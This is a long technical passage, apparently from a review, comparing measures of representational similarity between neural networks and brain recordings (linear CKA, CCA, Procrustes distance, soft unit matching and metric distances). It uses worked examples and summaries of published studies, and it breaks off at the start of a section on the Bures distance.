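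The test partly assumes what it sets out to show, because it takes for granted that layers at the same depth in differently seeded networks should be each other's closest match. Earlier work, including the original SVCCA paper, had suggested that intermediate layers in such networks have little in common. If that had been right, a measure that failed the test would have been correct.

Passing the test is still informative, because a measure can hardly reach 99.3% unless the corresponding layers share something. But the test uses only the order of the scores, so passing is weaker evidence about their values. A measure that detected only two or three large components could pass.

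Kornblith and colleagues also ran a check that doesn't rest on this assumption. They made their networks deeper and found that in a 66-layer version, more than half of the layers had high linear CKA with the last one. They then trained a simple classifier on each layer's activations. Accuracy stopped improving less than halfway through the network, as one would expect if the later layers added little.

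Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, started from the same assumption about seeds and later qualified it. They compared BERT models pretrained from different seeds. Under projection-weighted CCA, a model's seventh layer was further from the other model's seventh layer than from any other layer in its own model. Linear CKA could distinguish the other model's seventh layer from layers three steps away. At first this looked like a clear failure of projection-weighted CCA.

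But among 100 BERT models fine-tuned with different seeds, accuracy on one test with unfamiliar sentence patterns ranged from zero to nearly 60%. Ding and colleagues concluded that some of the sensitivity to seeds reflects real differences in what the models do. A measure that gives all these models high similarity scores would do well on the layer-matching test but miss those differences.

### Procrustes and the weight of small components

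Linear CKA isn't the only measure that ignores just rotations and overall scale. *Procrustes distance* rotates one centered representation onto the other as closely as possible and measures what is left:

```
min over rotations Q of ‖X − YQ‖²  =  ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2 Σ s_i
```

Here the s_i are the singular values of YᵀX, the matrix of dot products between the units of the two layers. Dividing Σ s_i by the sizes of X and Y gives a similarity between 0 and 1 that also ignores overall scale. Harvey, Larsen and Williams (2023), in *Duality of Bures and Shape Distances with Implications for Comparing Neural Representations*, set it beside linear CKA:

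```
Procrustes similarity  =  Σ s_i  / ( ‖X‖ · ‖Y‖ )

linear CKA             =  Σ s_i² / ( ‖XXᵀ‖ · ‖YYᵀ‖ )
```

Squaring shrinks small values relative to large ones. If one shared direction has s = 1 and another s = 0.1, the second contributes a tenth as much as the first to Procrustes and a hundredth as much to CKA. An appendix by Kornblith and colleagues suggests a geometric reason. Both numerators come from finding the matrix W that maximises tr(YᵀXW). Procrustes requires W to be a rotation, which has to treat every direction at full strength. For CKA, the only constraint is that the squared entries of W sum to one, so the best W concentrates on the directions that already match strongly. (The maximum is then √(Σ s_i²), which CKA squares.)

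The four-stimulus example shows the size of the effect:

| Pair | Mean CCA | Procrustes similarity | Linear CKA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AB and [a 0.1b] | 1 | 0.774 | 0.714 |
| AB and A | 1 | 0.707 | 0.707 |
| [a 0.1b] and A | 1 | 0.995 | 0.99995 |

In the last row, A does not distinguish photographs from drawings, while [a 0.1b] does so in a unit with 1% of the dog-car unit's variance. Deleting that unit lowers Procrustes similarity by about 0.005 and CKA by about 0.00005. In general, deleting a small component with a fraction v of the large one's variance lowers Procrustes similarity by about v/2 and CKA by about v²/2.

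Ding and colleagues measured this in BERT's last layer. They deleted principal components, smallest first, until the distance from the original layer exceeded the usual distance between two models with different seeds. They then tested how well a linear classifier could still predict a sentence's sentiment from the layer. The classifier's accuracy with all components present was 80%, and chance was 50%.

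| Measure | Components deleted before the change exceeds the seed baseline | Sentiment accuracy by then |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Projection-weighted CCA | about 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes distance | about 85% | 70% |
| Linear CKA | 97% | 63% |

Linear CKA didn't detect the deletion until only about 23 components of the 768-unit layer remained. Because each measure has its own baseline, this tests whether a deletion stands out from seed variation, not raw sensitivity. That is the relevant question for anyone comparing separately trained models.

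Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, started with random noise and adjusted it to maximise its similarity score against recordings from monkeys in five experiments. In one data set, the resulting artificial data reached a linear CKA close to 1, but a decoder trained on it was still worse than one trained on the real recordings at telling whether the animal was attending to colour or motion. In a simpler case with two components, the artificial data had to reach a much higher score with CKA than with Procrustes before it reproduced the smaller component.

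In one of the monkey data sets, a high Procrustes score guaranteed a high CKA score, but a high CKA score did not guarantee a high Procrustes score. Yamins and Nayebi (2026) prove a guarantee in the other direction in *Contravariance Theory*, but it is useful only when CKA is extremely close to 1. Their bound on the Procrustes error grows with the fourth root of 1 − CKA. At a CKA of 0.9999 this root is still 0.1, and the bound multiplies it by a factor that increases with the number of dimensions. When CKA is further from 1, the two scores can differ widely. Harvey and colleagues found two- to three-fold differences and advise against treating the scores as interchangeable.

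In noisy recordings, many of the smaller components are mostly noise, so CKA's very low weighting of them helps somewhat. But Procrustes is the safer choice when a low-variance signal might matter, as it did for sentiment in BERT.

### The same function with a CKA near zero

Procrustes and CKA both depend on how much of a layer's variance each signal accounts for. This is a weakness of both measures because a network can change those proportions without changing its output.

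Yamins and Nayebi prove this. They call two layers *weakly aligned* if an injective affine map, one that keeps distinct points distinct, takes the first layer's activations exactly to the second's for every input in the task. For layers of equal width, such a map is an invertible linear map plus a translation, which is the same class of transformations that leaves CCA unchanged.

Their construction works with the profiles a and b:

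1. Give the first network M copies of a unit with profile a and one unit with profile b.
2. Give the second network one unit with profile a and M copies of a unit with profile b.
3. Add a constant to every unit so that all activations are positive and rectification leaves them alone. Centering later removes it.
4. Wherever a unit has M copies, divide its outgoing weights by M.

The next layer receives the same input in both networks, so both compute the same function, and an invertible linear map connects the two hidden layers. Their centered kernel matrices are MK_A + K_B and K_A + MK_B. Therefore

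```
linear CKA = 2M / (M² + 1)
```

This is 0.20 for M = 10 and 0.02 for M = 100. Procrustes similarity is 2√M/(M + 1), which also tends to zero but more slowly; it is 0.57 for M = 10 and 0.20 for M = 100. CCA, restricted to the two dimensions that the units span, stays at 1.

The networks in this proof contain redundant copies, whereas the paper's main theorems concern *minimal* networks, which have none. The result therefore rules out any general guarantee that weakly aligned layers have high CKA, but it doesn't show that this fails in trained networks. Yamins and Nayebi also propose a fix, which is to keep one copy of each distinct unit, scale its responses to length one, and then compute CKA. Under their conditions, exactly aligned layers then score 1 again. However, this removes the scale information that Kornblith and colleagues wanted to preserve, since it doesn't distinguish AB from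 [a 0.1b]. A second version keeps a weighting based on the size of the network's weights and activations, but makes the comparison more complicated.

Measurement can also produce unequal copies. Neurons with similar tuning often sit close together, so an electrode array in one patch of cortex records many near-duplicates of some signals and none of others. Yamins and Nayebi consider a layer with K equally strong patches whose similarity patterns are unrelated. Comparing a single patch with the whole layer using RSA gives a score of 1/√K, or 0.5 for four patches, even though both recordings come from the same network. Adding electrodes in the same patch doesn't raise the score.

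Conversely, networks that compute entirely different functions can get a high similarity score. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) shows how this can happen in networks with rectified units or similar activation functions. One can add groups of units whose effects on the output cancel, copy another network's features into them, and then duplicate or enlarge them until they dominate the similarity matrix, all without changing the output. If the number of stimuli is at most one more than the number of input dimensions, this can typically bring the correlation with almost any reference matrix as close to 1 or −1 as one likes. CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 pixel values each, so this applies to comparisons with up to 3,073 images.

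These networks were built to make a point, and training might not produce others like them. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth (2026), in *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses*, give a reason to think it sometimes does. When the inputs have symmetries, many different codes serve a network equally well, and some of them aren't rotations of one another. They found that stochastic gradient descent, the noisy method used in most training, can produce sparse codes that keep drifting among these alternatives, and the similarity matrices drift with them. The same thing happened in networks trained to encode images, where the symmetry is hidden in the data. This weakens the training-dynamics argument, because in these cases gradient descent itself produces differences that change a rotation-invariant score but don't affect the network's function.

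## The case for matching individual units

In AB, one unit distinguishes dogs from cars and another distinguishes photographs from drawings. After a 45-degree rotation, each of the two units mixes both distinctions. CKA, CCA and Procrustes distance all ignore this change. A measure should detect it if separately trained networks tend to develop the same individual units. Khosla and Williams (2023) call this idea the *convergent basis hypothesis* in *Soft Matching Distance*. Under the *arbitrary basis hypothesis*, networks share a subspace of activity, but each divides it among its units differently. A measure based on the convergent basis hypothesis must still ignore permutations of the units, because their numbering is arbitrary.

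### Why a rotation can be a real change

The weight-compensation argument holds in a linear network. *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (2023) gives the two-layer case, in which the second layer inverts any rotation of the first. Khosla and Williams object that real networks apply a nonlinear function to each unit separately, usually ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. If two units receive the inputs (1, −1), ReLU outputs (1, 0). If a 45-degree rotation first turns those inputs into (√2, 0), ReLU leaves them unchanged, and undoing the rotation afterwards gives (1, −1), which keeps the −1 that the original network replaced with zero.

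Kapoor, Srivastava and Khosla (2025), in *Bridging Critical Gaps in Convergent Learning*, start from the fact that ReLU outputs are never negative. If a rotation keeps every non-negative pattern non-negative, its matrix has no negative entries. Its columns are orthogonal, so no two of them can be nonzero in the same row. Each column therefore has exactly one nonzero entry, which must be 1, so the rotation is a permutation. But requiring this of every non-negative pattern is a strong condition. If two units are always about equally active, their patterns lie near the diagonal between the axes, and a rotation of a few degrees keeps them all positive.

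With ReLU, a unit can also be multiplied by a positive number, and the next layer can undo the scaling. A measure invariant only to permutations can be made invariant to these scalings too without becoming invariant to every invertible linear map, as a rotation-invariant measure would.

Yamins and Nayebi prove that nonlinearities can force units to match. Suppose two networks are weakly aligned, meaning that an exact affine map links them, just before the nonlinearity at two successive layers. Then every unit used for the task in the earlier layer has a counterpart in the other network, up to rescaling. A ReLU unit counts as used if its input crosses zero on the task and the next layer gives it nonzero weight. The crossing creates a kink in the next layer's response that an affine map can't remove. If the task requires at least m used units in a layer of d units, at least a fraction m/d of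 the layer's units match. Yamins and Nayebi conclude that the choice of measure matters little for hard tasks. However, real networks never align exactly, and the version of the result for approximate alignment guarantees only approximate matches.

Some axes also have practical advantages for brains. To pass on the dog-car signal, a downstream neuron needs one connection from AB but two from its rotation. In *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*, Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) report that the axes they found in brains and convolutional networks reduce wiring and the number of active neurons, and improve generalisation under biologically realistic constraints.

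### Matching units one to one

For two layers of equal width, the *permutation distance* (Khosla and Williams call it the one-to-one matching distance) is

```
d_P(X, Y) = min over permutations P of ‖X − YP‖
```

This is Procrustes distance with permutations in place of rotations. It too is a metric, for reasons that apply to a whole family of such distances. Its square is a sum over pairs of matched units, so finding it is a *linear assignment problem*: write down the squared distance between every unit of X and every unit of Y, then pick one entry from each row and each column so that the total is as small as possible. For AB and its rotation the table is

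| | (a + b)/√2 | (a − b)/√2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| a | 0.586 | 0.586 |
| b | 0.586 | 3.414 |

Matching the units in the order listed gives a total squared distance of 0.586 + 3.414 = 4. Swapping them reduces it to 1.172, so the permutation distance is √1.172, or about 1.08. The same pair has a CKA of 1 and a Procrustes distance of 0.

Two layers of 64 units can be matched in about 10⁸⁹ ways, but the best matching can be found without trying them all. If each unit can be matched fractionally to several partners, with fractions that sum to one for every unit on both sides, the search becomes a linear programme. Its minimum lies at a corner of the set of allowed solutions, and by a theorem of Birkhoff and von Neumann the corners are exactly the permutations.

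*Towards Understanding Learning Representations* (2018) takes a middle position and looks for the smallest groups of units that span the same subspace in both networks. If most of these groups contain only one unit, the networks agree unit by unit. AB and its rotation match only as a group of two.

One-to-one matching fails when layers differ in width, because some units have no partner. Padding the narrower layer with silent units makes the subtraction possible, but it puts [a b] at a distance of √2 from [a a b b], even though the second layer only repeats the units of the first.

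Another way round the problem is *semi-matching*, which Khosla and Williams base on analyses in *Convergent Learning* (2015), by Yixuan Li and co-workers. It pairs each unit of X with its most correlated unit in Y, even if another unit has already taken that partner, and averages the correlations. A *rectangular* matching forbids sharing but ignores the leftover units of the wider layer. Khosla and Williams show what goes wrong with two uncorrelated networks of three units each and a third network that contains all six. The representations A, B and AB behave in the same way:

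| Comparison | Semi-matching | Rectangular matching | Soft matching |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A with AB | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| AB with A | 0.5 | undefined | 0.5 |
| B with AB | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| A with B | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under both older scores, A and B are each perfectly similar to AB but completely dissimilar to each other, so a wide enough layer will look similar to almost anything.

### How soft matching handles unequal widths

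Khosla and Williams avoid these results by treating the comparison as a transport problem. Each of the p units of X is a warehouse holding 1/p of the goods, and each of the q units of Y is a warehouse that needs 1/q. Moving goods from unit i to unit j costs the squared distance between their response profiles. The *soft matching distance* is the square root of the cheapest total:

```
d_T(X, Y) = √( min over P of  Σ P_ij ‖x_i − y_j‖² )

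subject to:  P_ij ≥ 0,   each row of P sums to 1/p,   each column sums to 1/q
```

Take X = [a b] and Y = [a b c]. Units a and b in X each hold 1/2 of the goods, and each unit of Y must receive 1/3. The best plan sends 1/3 from a to a and 1/3 from b to b, which adds nothing to the total. It sends the remaining 1/6 from each to c, which adds 2 per unit of goods. The total is 2/3, and the distance is its square root, about 0.82. When the widths are equal, the best plan can again be a permutation, and d_T is d_P divided by the square root of the width.

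The distance is symmetric because reversing a plan changes neither the distances between matched units nor their weights. The triangle inequality follows from chaining the optimal plan from X to Z with the optimal plan from Z to Y, so that the weight arriving at each unit of Z is passed on in the second plan's proportions. The result is a valid plan from X to Y, though perhaps not the optimal one. On every route, the direct distance is at most the sum of the two stages, and taking the root mean square over all routes preserves this inequality, so d_T(X, Y) ≤ d_T(X, Z) + d_T(Z, Y). Khosla and Williams get both properties at once by recognising d_T as the 2-Wasserstein distance, a standard distance between probability distributions. The distance is zero when the two layers contain the same profiles in the same proportions, as with [a b] and [a a b b].

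Most experiments report a correlation version of unit matching. It centers each unit, scales it to length one, and finds the plan that maximizes Σ P_ij (x_i·y_j). For layers of equal width, the score is the average correlation between matched units, which is 0.71 for AB and its rotation. Because each unit is rescaled separately, AB and [2a b] score 1, compared with 0.86 under linear CKA. Unlike linear CKA, this score can change when a layer is rotated but stays the same when its units are individually rescaled.

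### What happens when one network is rotated

The best of many possible matchings will score fairly well even if the axes are arbitrary, so a high matching score doesn't by itself show that individual units recur. A more informative test is to multiply one network's activations by a random rotation and match again. If the axes are arbitrary, the score shouldn't change much.

Khosla and Williams gradually rotated one network's axes from their original orientation to a random one. They compared ResNet20 networks trained on CIFAR-10 from different seeds, ResNet20 with VGG16 (another convolutional architecture), and networks trained on CIFAR-10 with networks trained on CIFAR-100 (a similar dataset with 100 classes). In all three comparisons, the soft matching score fell as the rotation increased, in both early and late layers.

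Kapoor and colleagues trained pairs of convolutional networks from different seeds on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and on CIFAR-100, and applied a random rotation at each convolutional layer. They report percentage changes as high as 202%, which is possible only if they divided by the rotated score. The last two columns below show these changes as falls from the original score. All ranges run from the lowest to the highest layer.

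| Network | Score, ImageNet | Score after rotation, ImageNet | Fall, ImageNet | Fall, CIFAR-100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet18 | 0.20 to 0.72 | 0.15 to 0.58 | 9% to 67% | 6% to 34% |
| ResNet50 | 0.23 to 0.79 | 0.14 to 0.74 | 3% to 64% | −3% to 26% |
| VGG16 | 0.29 to 0.75 | 0.18 to 0.60 | 18% to 45% | 5% to 39% |
| VGG19 | 0.29 to 0.80 | 0.17 to 0.56 | 30% to 47% | 2% to 26% |

Rotation lowered the match in all but at least one case, a ResNet50 layer on CIFAR-100, so the axes aren't arbitrary in these networks. But Kapoor and colleagues also take the unrotated scores as a sign of strong one-to-one correspondence between neurons. That claim is too strong, because scores were still as high as 0.74 after a random rotation.

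The effect of rotation depends on the kind of network. It reduced the mean score by 15% in a pair of ResNet50 networks trained without labels, but made no detectable difference in vision transformers trained on ImageNet. Kapoor and colleagues suggest that this is because transformers use a smoother nonlinearity than ReLU and often have none at the layer's output.

Robinson and Bonner (2025), in *What governs the emergence of brain-like specialized neurons in artificial neural networks?*, complicate that explanation. They predicted one person's brain scans from a model's units, kept only the units with the largest weights, and repeated the procedure after randomly rotating the model. In some transformers, a small subset of the original units predicted the scans much better than an equally small subset after rotation, even though the layers had no nonlinearity at their output. With the same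 architecture, training without labels or on images paired with text produced more of this specialisation than ordinary ImageNet training. An optimiser such as Adam is one possible cause, because it adjusts the step for each weight separately and so singles out the unit axes even where the architecture doesn't.

Srivastava, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks*, trained 180 networks on CIFAR-10 while rewarding or penalising soft matching with a reference network. For every layer tested, the rewarded networks classified images more accurately than the penalised ones (p < 10⁻⁴). This is weaker evidence than it seems that networks benefit from particular axes, because the penalty may have damaged their geometry as well. A network can lower its soft matching score by changing either one.

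### Linear, rotation and permutation scores compared

Kapoor and colleagues also measured how much each increase in the alignment's flexibility helps. For pairs of networks trained from different seeds, they fitted a linear regression, a rotation and a permutation, then correlated the aligned activations. To keep this manageable, they used one value per channel, from the centre of the image.

Regression scored only slightly higher than rotation in the vision networks and in Pythia-160m, a small language model. Allowing unequal stretching therefore improves the match very little for networks that differ only in their seed, which favours the invariance class of CKA and Procrustes over that of CCA. Permutation scored clearly lower than rotation, so the units match only in part.

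All three scores declined from early to later layers. On 17 sets of altered images, such as sketches and silhouettes, early layers stayed aligned while later ones diverged, and the divergence was greater where accuracy was lower.

Most of the alignment appeared within the first pass through the training data, well before accuracy levelled off. Kapoor and colleagues see this as evidence against the idea behind Yamins and Nayebi's theorems, that hard tasks force networks into similar solutions. They propose shared input statistics and architecture as the main causes. But one pass through ImageNet covers over a million images, and they didn't establish when in that pass the alignment appeared. They also tracked it with Procrustes scores, which can't show when the unit axes converged.

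The ordering was different in brain scans of four people who viewed the same 1,000 images. Soft matching came close to Procrustes, and regression did substantially better than both. Individual voxels therefore correspond well across people, but each voxel combines signals from many neurons, so the result doesn't establish whether single neurons correspond too.

### Features spread over many units

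One objection is that units may be the wrong thing to match. According to the *superposition hypothesis*, networks represent more features than they have units by spreading each feature over several units. *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (Longon, Klindt and Khosla, 2025) calculates that if one network gives each feature its own unit and the other mixes n features equally in each unit, the best correlations are multiplied by 1/√n. With n = 2 this factor is 0.71, the same as for AB and its rotation.

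One study trained pairs of small networks to encode 64 features in 8, 16 or 32 units. Even for features that both networks represented, almost every unit's best match had a correlation below 0.5. The study then used sparse autoencoders, which re-express activity as a larger set of rarely active features, and matched those features instead. The scores rose sharply for networks with 16 or 32 units, approaching 1 for 32, but fell for those with 8, where the two networks shared few features. In larger networks, the method raised the scores in both vision-transformer layers tested and in a deep layer of ResNet50, but lowered them in an intermediate ResNet50 layer.

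This keeps matching viable but gives up part of the original claim, because the recurring features are now ones that another algorithm has extracted. Longon and colleagues acknowledge that the autoencoders may partly construct new representations rather than recover existing ones.

### Noise and missing neurons

Soft matching has to move all the mass, so a noisy unit or one without a counterpart still gets a partner and distorts the other matches. Kapoor, Williams and Khosla (2026), in *Partial Soft-Matching Distance for Neural Representational Comparison with Partial Unit Correspondence*, allow some units to remain unmatched. In brain scans, their method automatically excluded unreliable voxels and matched corresponding brain areas more precisely. However, partial matching violates the triangle inequality, as semi-matching does. If a plan needs to move only half the mass, A and AB are at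 distance 0, and so are AB and B, but A and B are not.

Subsampling is harder to fix. An electrode array records a tiny fraction of the neurons in an area, so two samples from the same area may contain few true counterparts. The rotation test helps because it uses the same sample before and after the rotation. A clear fall in the matching score is good evidence for shared axes, but if the score doesn't fall, the electrodes could simply have missed the matching neurons.

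Soft matching is also sensitive to the proportion of each neuron type. Suppose one recording contains ten neurons with profile a and one with profile b, and the other contains one with profile a and ten with profile b. Soft matching can then match only 2/11 of the total weight between neurons of the same type. This gives a score of 0.18, close to the linear CKA of 0.20, even though both recordings contain the same two types of neuron.

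## The case for distances that obey the triangle inequality

Some studies compare dozens of brain regions or thousands of networks at once. The scores then have to be consistent across pairs as well as informative about each pair. If X is close to Z and Z is close to Y, X and Y shouldn't be far apart.

A *metric* guarantees this consistency. It is a function d that meets three conditions for all representations X, Y and Z:

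```
equivalence:           d(X, Y) = 0 exactly when X and Y are equivalent
symmetry:              d(X, Y) = d(Y, X)
triangle inequality:   d(X, Y) ≤ d(X, Z) + d(Z, Y)
```

The researcher decides which representations count as equivalent by choosing an invariance class. Linear regression isn't symmetric, so it can't be a metric. CKA, CCA and the usual forms of RSA are symmetric, but Williams and colleagues point out that the dissimilarities people derive from them can break the triangle inequality.

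### Three networks whose distances don't add up

The obvious way to turn CKA into a dissimilarity is to subtract it from 1. The representations A, AB and B from the four-stimulus example show what goes wrong:

| Pair | CKA | 1 − CKA | arccos(CKA) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A and AB | 0.71 | 0.29 | 45° |
| AB and B | 0.71 | 0.29 | 45° |
| A and B | 0 | 1 | 90° |

Under 1 − CKA, the distance from A to B through AB is 0.59, but the direct distance is 1. The angles satisfy the triangle inequality and place AB exactly halfway between A and B.

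An identity that Harvey and colleagues give for centered kernel matrices explains the failure:

```
1 − CKA  =  ½ · ‖ K_X/‖K_X‖ − K_Y/‖K_Y‖ ‖²
```

1 − CKA is half of a squared distance, and squared distances can violate the triangle inequality even on a straight line. For the points 0, 1 and 2, the squared distance from 0 to 2 is 4, but the squared distances from 0 to 1 and from 1 to 2 add up to only 2. Taking the square root of 1 − CKA restores the triangle inequality, as does using the arccosine of CKA, which is the angle between the two kernel matrices.

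Clustering relies on the triangle inequality to keep clusters compact. If every member lies within a distance r of one central member, any two members lie within 2r of each other. Under 1 − CKA, a cluster of radius about 0.29 around AB contains both A and B, even though their dissimilarity is 1, the largest possible.

Fast nearest-neighbour search uses the inequality to skip candidates. Suppose we want the network closest to A, and we already know how far every network is from B. The triangle inequality implies

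```
d(A, AB) ≥ d(A, B) − d(B, AB)
```

With 1 − CKA, the right side is 1 − 0.29 = 0.71. A search that had already found a network at a dissimilarity of 0.5 from A would therefore discard AB without checking it, even though AB's dissimilarity from A is 0.29.

Embedding methods represent each network as a point, so that distances between points match distances between networks. Three points in a Euclidean space of any dimension cannot be 0.29, 0.29 and 1 apart, because 0.29 + 0.29 is less than 1.

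### Why alignment over a group gives a metric

Williams and colleagues built a family of metrics from statistical shape analysis, a field that compares configurations of points after removing differences in position, orientation and size. They first process each representation separately, for example by centering it, so that all of them become n × p matrices. Then they align one matrix with another and measure the remaining difference. With X and Y now standing for the processed matrices and G for the set of allowed alignments, their two propositions concern these distances:

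```
Euclidean:   d(X, Y) = min over T in G of ‖X − YT‖

angular:     θ(X, Y) = min over T in G of arccos( tr(XᵀYT) ),   with ‖X‖ = ‖Y‖ = 1
```

Each is a metric if G is a *group* of linear *isometries*. A group contains the identity, the inverse of each member and the product of any two members. An isometry leaves all distances unchanged. The linear isometries here are the rotations, so G can be the set of all rotations or any subset that is itself a group.

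The proof of the triangle inequality is short. Let R be the best alignment of Z onto X, and T the best alignment of Y onto Z. Then

```
d(X, Y)  ≤  ‖X − YTR‖                      TR is in the group
         ≤  ‖X − ZR‖ + ‖ZR − YTR‖          ordinary triangle inequality
         =  ‖X − ZR‖ + ‖Z − YT‖            R is an isometry
         =  d(X, Z) + d(Z, Y)
```

The first line holds because the minimum over G can't exceed the value at any member of G. The same steps work for the angular version because the angle between two matrices of norm one is the length of the shortest path between them on the unit sphere, so angles also satisfy the triangle inequality. Symmetry uses both conditions too: ‖X − YT‖ equals ‖XT⁻¹ − Y‖ because T⁻¹ is an isometry, and T⁻¹ is an allowed alignment because G is a group.

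The result fails if we drop either condition. If G lets us multiply a single unit by any nonzero number, it is a group but not one of isometries. For the representations 10a, a and y = (a + b)/√2, the distance is then 0 from 10a to a and 0.71 from a to y, but 7.07 from 10a to y, which violates the triangle inequality. Symmetry fails as well, since the distance from y to 10a is only 0.71. Minimising over all invertible linear maps has the same defect, so a metric that ignores those maps has to remove their effect before the alignment.

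The triangle inequality can also fail when two transformations in G combine into one outside G. Suppose G contains only rotations of up to 45 degrees. Turning AB by 45 degrees twice gives two steps of distance 0, but the first and last representations are a positive distance apart because no rotation in G connects them. A rule that ignored image shifts of up to two pixels would have the same flaw, since two such shifts can add up to four pixels.

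### Permutation, rotation and partial whitening

Permutations satisfy both conditions because they are rotations, and their inverses and products are also permutations. The permutation distance for one-to-one unit matching is therefore a metric.

If G contains all rotations and the processing step only centers the data, the Euclidean version is Procrustes distance. The best rotation has a closed form. Since

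```
‖X − YQ‖² = ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2 tr(XᵀYQ)
```

we need the rotation Q that maximises the trace. Write XᵀY = USVᵀ, where U and V are rotations and S is a diagonal matrix holding the singular values s_i. Then tr(XᵀYQ) = tr(SZ) = Σ s_i z_ii, where Z = VᵀQU. Z is itself a rotation, so none of its entries exceeds 1, and the largest possible trace is Σ s_i. It occurs when Z is the identity, which gives Q = VUᵀ.

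The Euclidean version is sensitive to overall scale. The angular version removes this sensitivity by scaling each representation to length one, and it equals the arccosine of Procrustes similarity.

To cover the range between rotation invariance and linear invariance, Williams and colleagues whiten each representation partly before aligning it:

```
X_α = CX · ( αI + (1 − α)(XᵀCX)^(−1/2) ),     0 ≤ α ≤ 1
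```

With α = 1 this only centers the data. With α = 0 it whitens them completely, so that the metric ignores every invertible linear map, and the angular distance becomes the arccosine of mean CCA. In between, a direction in which the centered data have singular value σ ends up with

```
ασ + (1 − α)
```

Partial whitening thus pulls all the singular values towards 1. AB has singular values 1 and 1, and [a 0.1b] has 1 and 0.1. At α = 0.5, the small one rises from 0.1 to 0.55:

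| α | Singular values of [a 0.1b] after whitening | Angular distance from AB |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 and 0.10 | 39.3° |
| 0.5 | 1 and 0.55 | 16.2° |
| 0 | 1 and 1 | 0° |

Since whitening happens separately for each network and the alignment uses only rotations, the proof covers every fixed α. But at intermediate values of α, the distance depends on the scale of the activations, because the formula adds a term that changes with scale to one that doesn't. Multiplying all activations in both layers by 100 raises the distance at α = 0.5 from 16.2° to 38.8°, almost the value for no whitening. Adding stimuli has a similar effect, because XᵀCX is a sum over stimuli. The same α can therefore produce different amounts of whitening in different studies unless they standardise the activations first.

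Being a metric doesn't make a distance informative either. At α = 0, the distance between the wide-layer examples G and H is 0, just as their mean CCA was 1.

For convolutional layers, Williams and colleagues propose a group of transformations that rotate the channels and shift the image grid horizontally or vertically, with pixels wrapping around at the edges. If the group instead included every rotation of the flattened layer, where each position in each channel is a separate unit, an image with scrambled positions would count as equivalent to the original. In their trained networks, the best shift was usually close to zero, so they dropped the shifts and rotated only the channels. Alignment then also takes much less computation, which grows with the cube of the number of units, because only the channels count as units.

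### How often violations occur, and when they matter

Williams and colleagues looked for violations of the triangle inequality in two large collections. One contained Allen Brain Observatory recordings from 48 regions of the mouse brain during 1,600 frames of a film. The other contained 2,000 networks drawn at random from NAS-Bench-101, a database of more than 420,000 image-classification architectures. They counted a pair as a violation if the distance between its two members was greater than the sum of their distances to some third member of the collection.

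| Collection | Dissimilarity | Pairs with a violation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mouse brain regions | CCA-type score, α = 1 | 17 of 1,128 (1.5%) |
| Mouse brain regions | RSA with Spearman correlation | 14 of 1,128 (1.2%) |
| Networks, first layer | CCA-type score, α = 1 | 10,128 of 100,000 (10.1%) |

The CCA-type score is one minus the mean correlation after alignment, as in earlier CCA studies. At α = 1 there is no whitening, so the score is one minus Procrustes similarity.

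Williams and colleagues had expected more violations of the triangle inequality in large collections of similar networks. The arccosine is close to a straight line for low similarities but bends sharply near 1, so subtracting the similarity from 1 distorts small distances most. A larger collection also gives each pair more chances of a violation. A pair of brain regions has 46 possible intermediates, whereas a pair of networks can have up to 1,998, so the 10% and 1.5% aren't directly comparable. The counts also don't measure how large the violations were.

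Williams and colleagues built two hierarchical clusterings of the regions in the mouse data, one from the uncorrected score and one from the corresponding metric. The two trees were about 85% similar. But the arccosine changes the spacing of all the distances, including those that never violated the inequality, and the clustering method they used (Ward's) depends on spacing. Some of the 15% disagreement could therefore come from the rescaling alone. It's also hard to say whether 85% is low without knowing how similar two trees built from different samples of neurons would be. The comparison doesn't establish which tree is closer to the anatomy.

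The arccosine and subtraction from 1 both reverse the order of similarities, so they rank all pairs identically, and many analyses depend only on that ranking. An exhaustive nearest-neighbour search finds the same neighbours with either. Hierarchical clustering that joins groups by their closest or their most distant members also makes the same merges. The layer-matching test of Kornblith and colleagues would have produced the same accuracy with arccos(CKA).

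The correction matters for methods that use the sizes of the distances or skip comparisons, and it takes only one extra function call. The same correction works for Spearman RSA, because Spearman's correlation is the cosine of the angle between two centered lists of ranks.

However, some questions are better answered with a score that isn't a metric. AB contains everything in A and more. Regression captures this asymmetry, with an R² of 1 when it predicts A from AB and 0.5 when it predicts AB from A. A neuroscientist who wants to know whether a model includes all the signals in a brain area may prefer that asymmetric answer to a single distance.

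### Giving each network coordinates

Many statistical methods, including ordinary regression, need a list of coordinates for each item. The triangle inequality is necessary for turning distances into exact Euclidean coordinates, but it isn't sufficient.

Angular CKA distances can't always be reproduced in Euclidean space. The single-unit representations [a], [b] and [c] are all 90° apart, so in Euclidean space they would form an equilateral triangle with sides of length 90. The representation [a b] is 45° from both [a] and [b], so it would have to sit at the midpoint of the side between them. Likewise, [a c] would have to sit at the midpoint of the side between [a] and [c]. Those midpoints are 45 apart, but the angular CKA distance between [a b] and [a c] is 60°.

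An approximate embedding may still be good enough. Williams and colleagues used multidimensional scaling, which places points so that their distances match the given ones as closely as possible. With enough dimensions, 95% of the distances were off by at most about 5% for brain regions and 10% for networks. About 20 dimensions were enough for a good embedding. Embedding directly in two dimensions, as earlier work had done for plots, distorted the distances badly and produced a qualitatively different picture. Williams and colleagues advise embedding in about 20 dimensions first and then plotting the two largest principal components.

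Related brain regions had nearby coordinates, and a regression on the coordinates predicted each region's place in an anatomical hierarchy. In the networks, coordinates from the first layer predicted test accuracy moderately well, even though all 2,000 networks had the same architecture in that layer, so training must have passed information about the later layers back to the first. These regressions used only the metric version, so they don't show that the uncorrected score would have done worse.

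### Procrustes distance without an alignment

Procrustes distance appears to require a rotation from one network's units to the other's, which RSA and CKA avoid. Harvey and colleagues show that it can also be computed from the kernel matrices alone. For centered linear kernel matrices, it equals the *Bures distance*:

```
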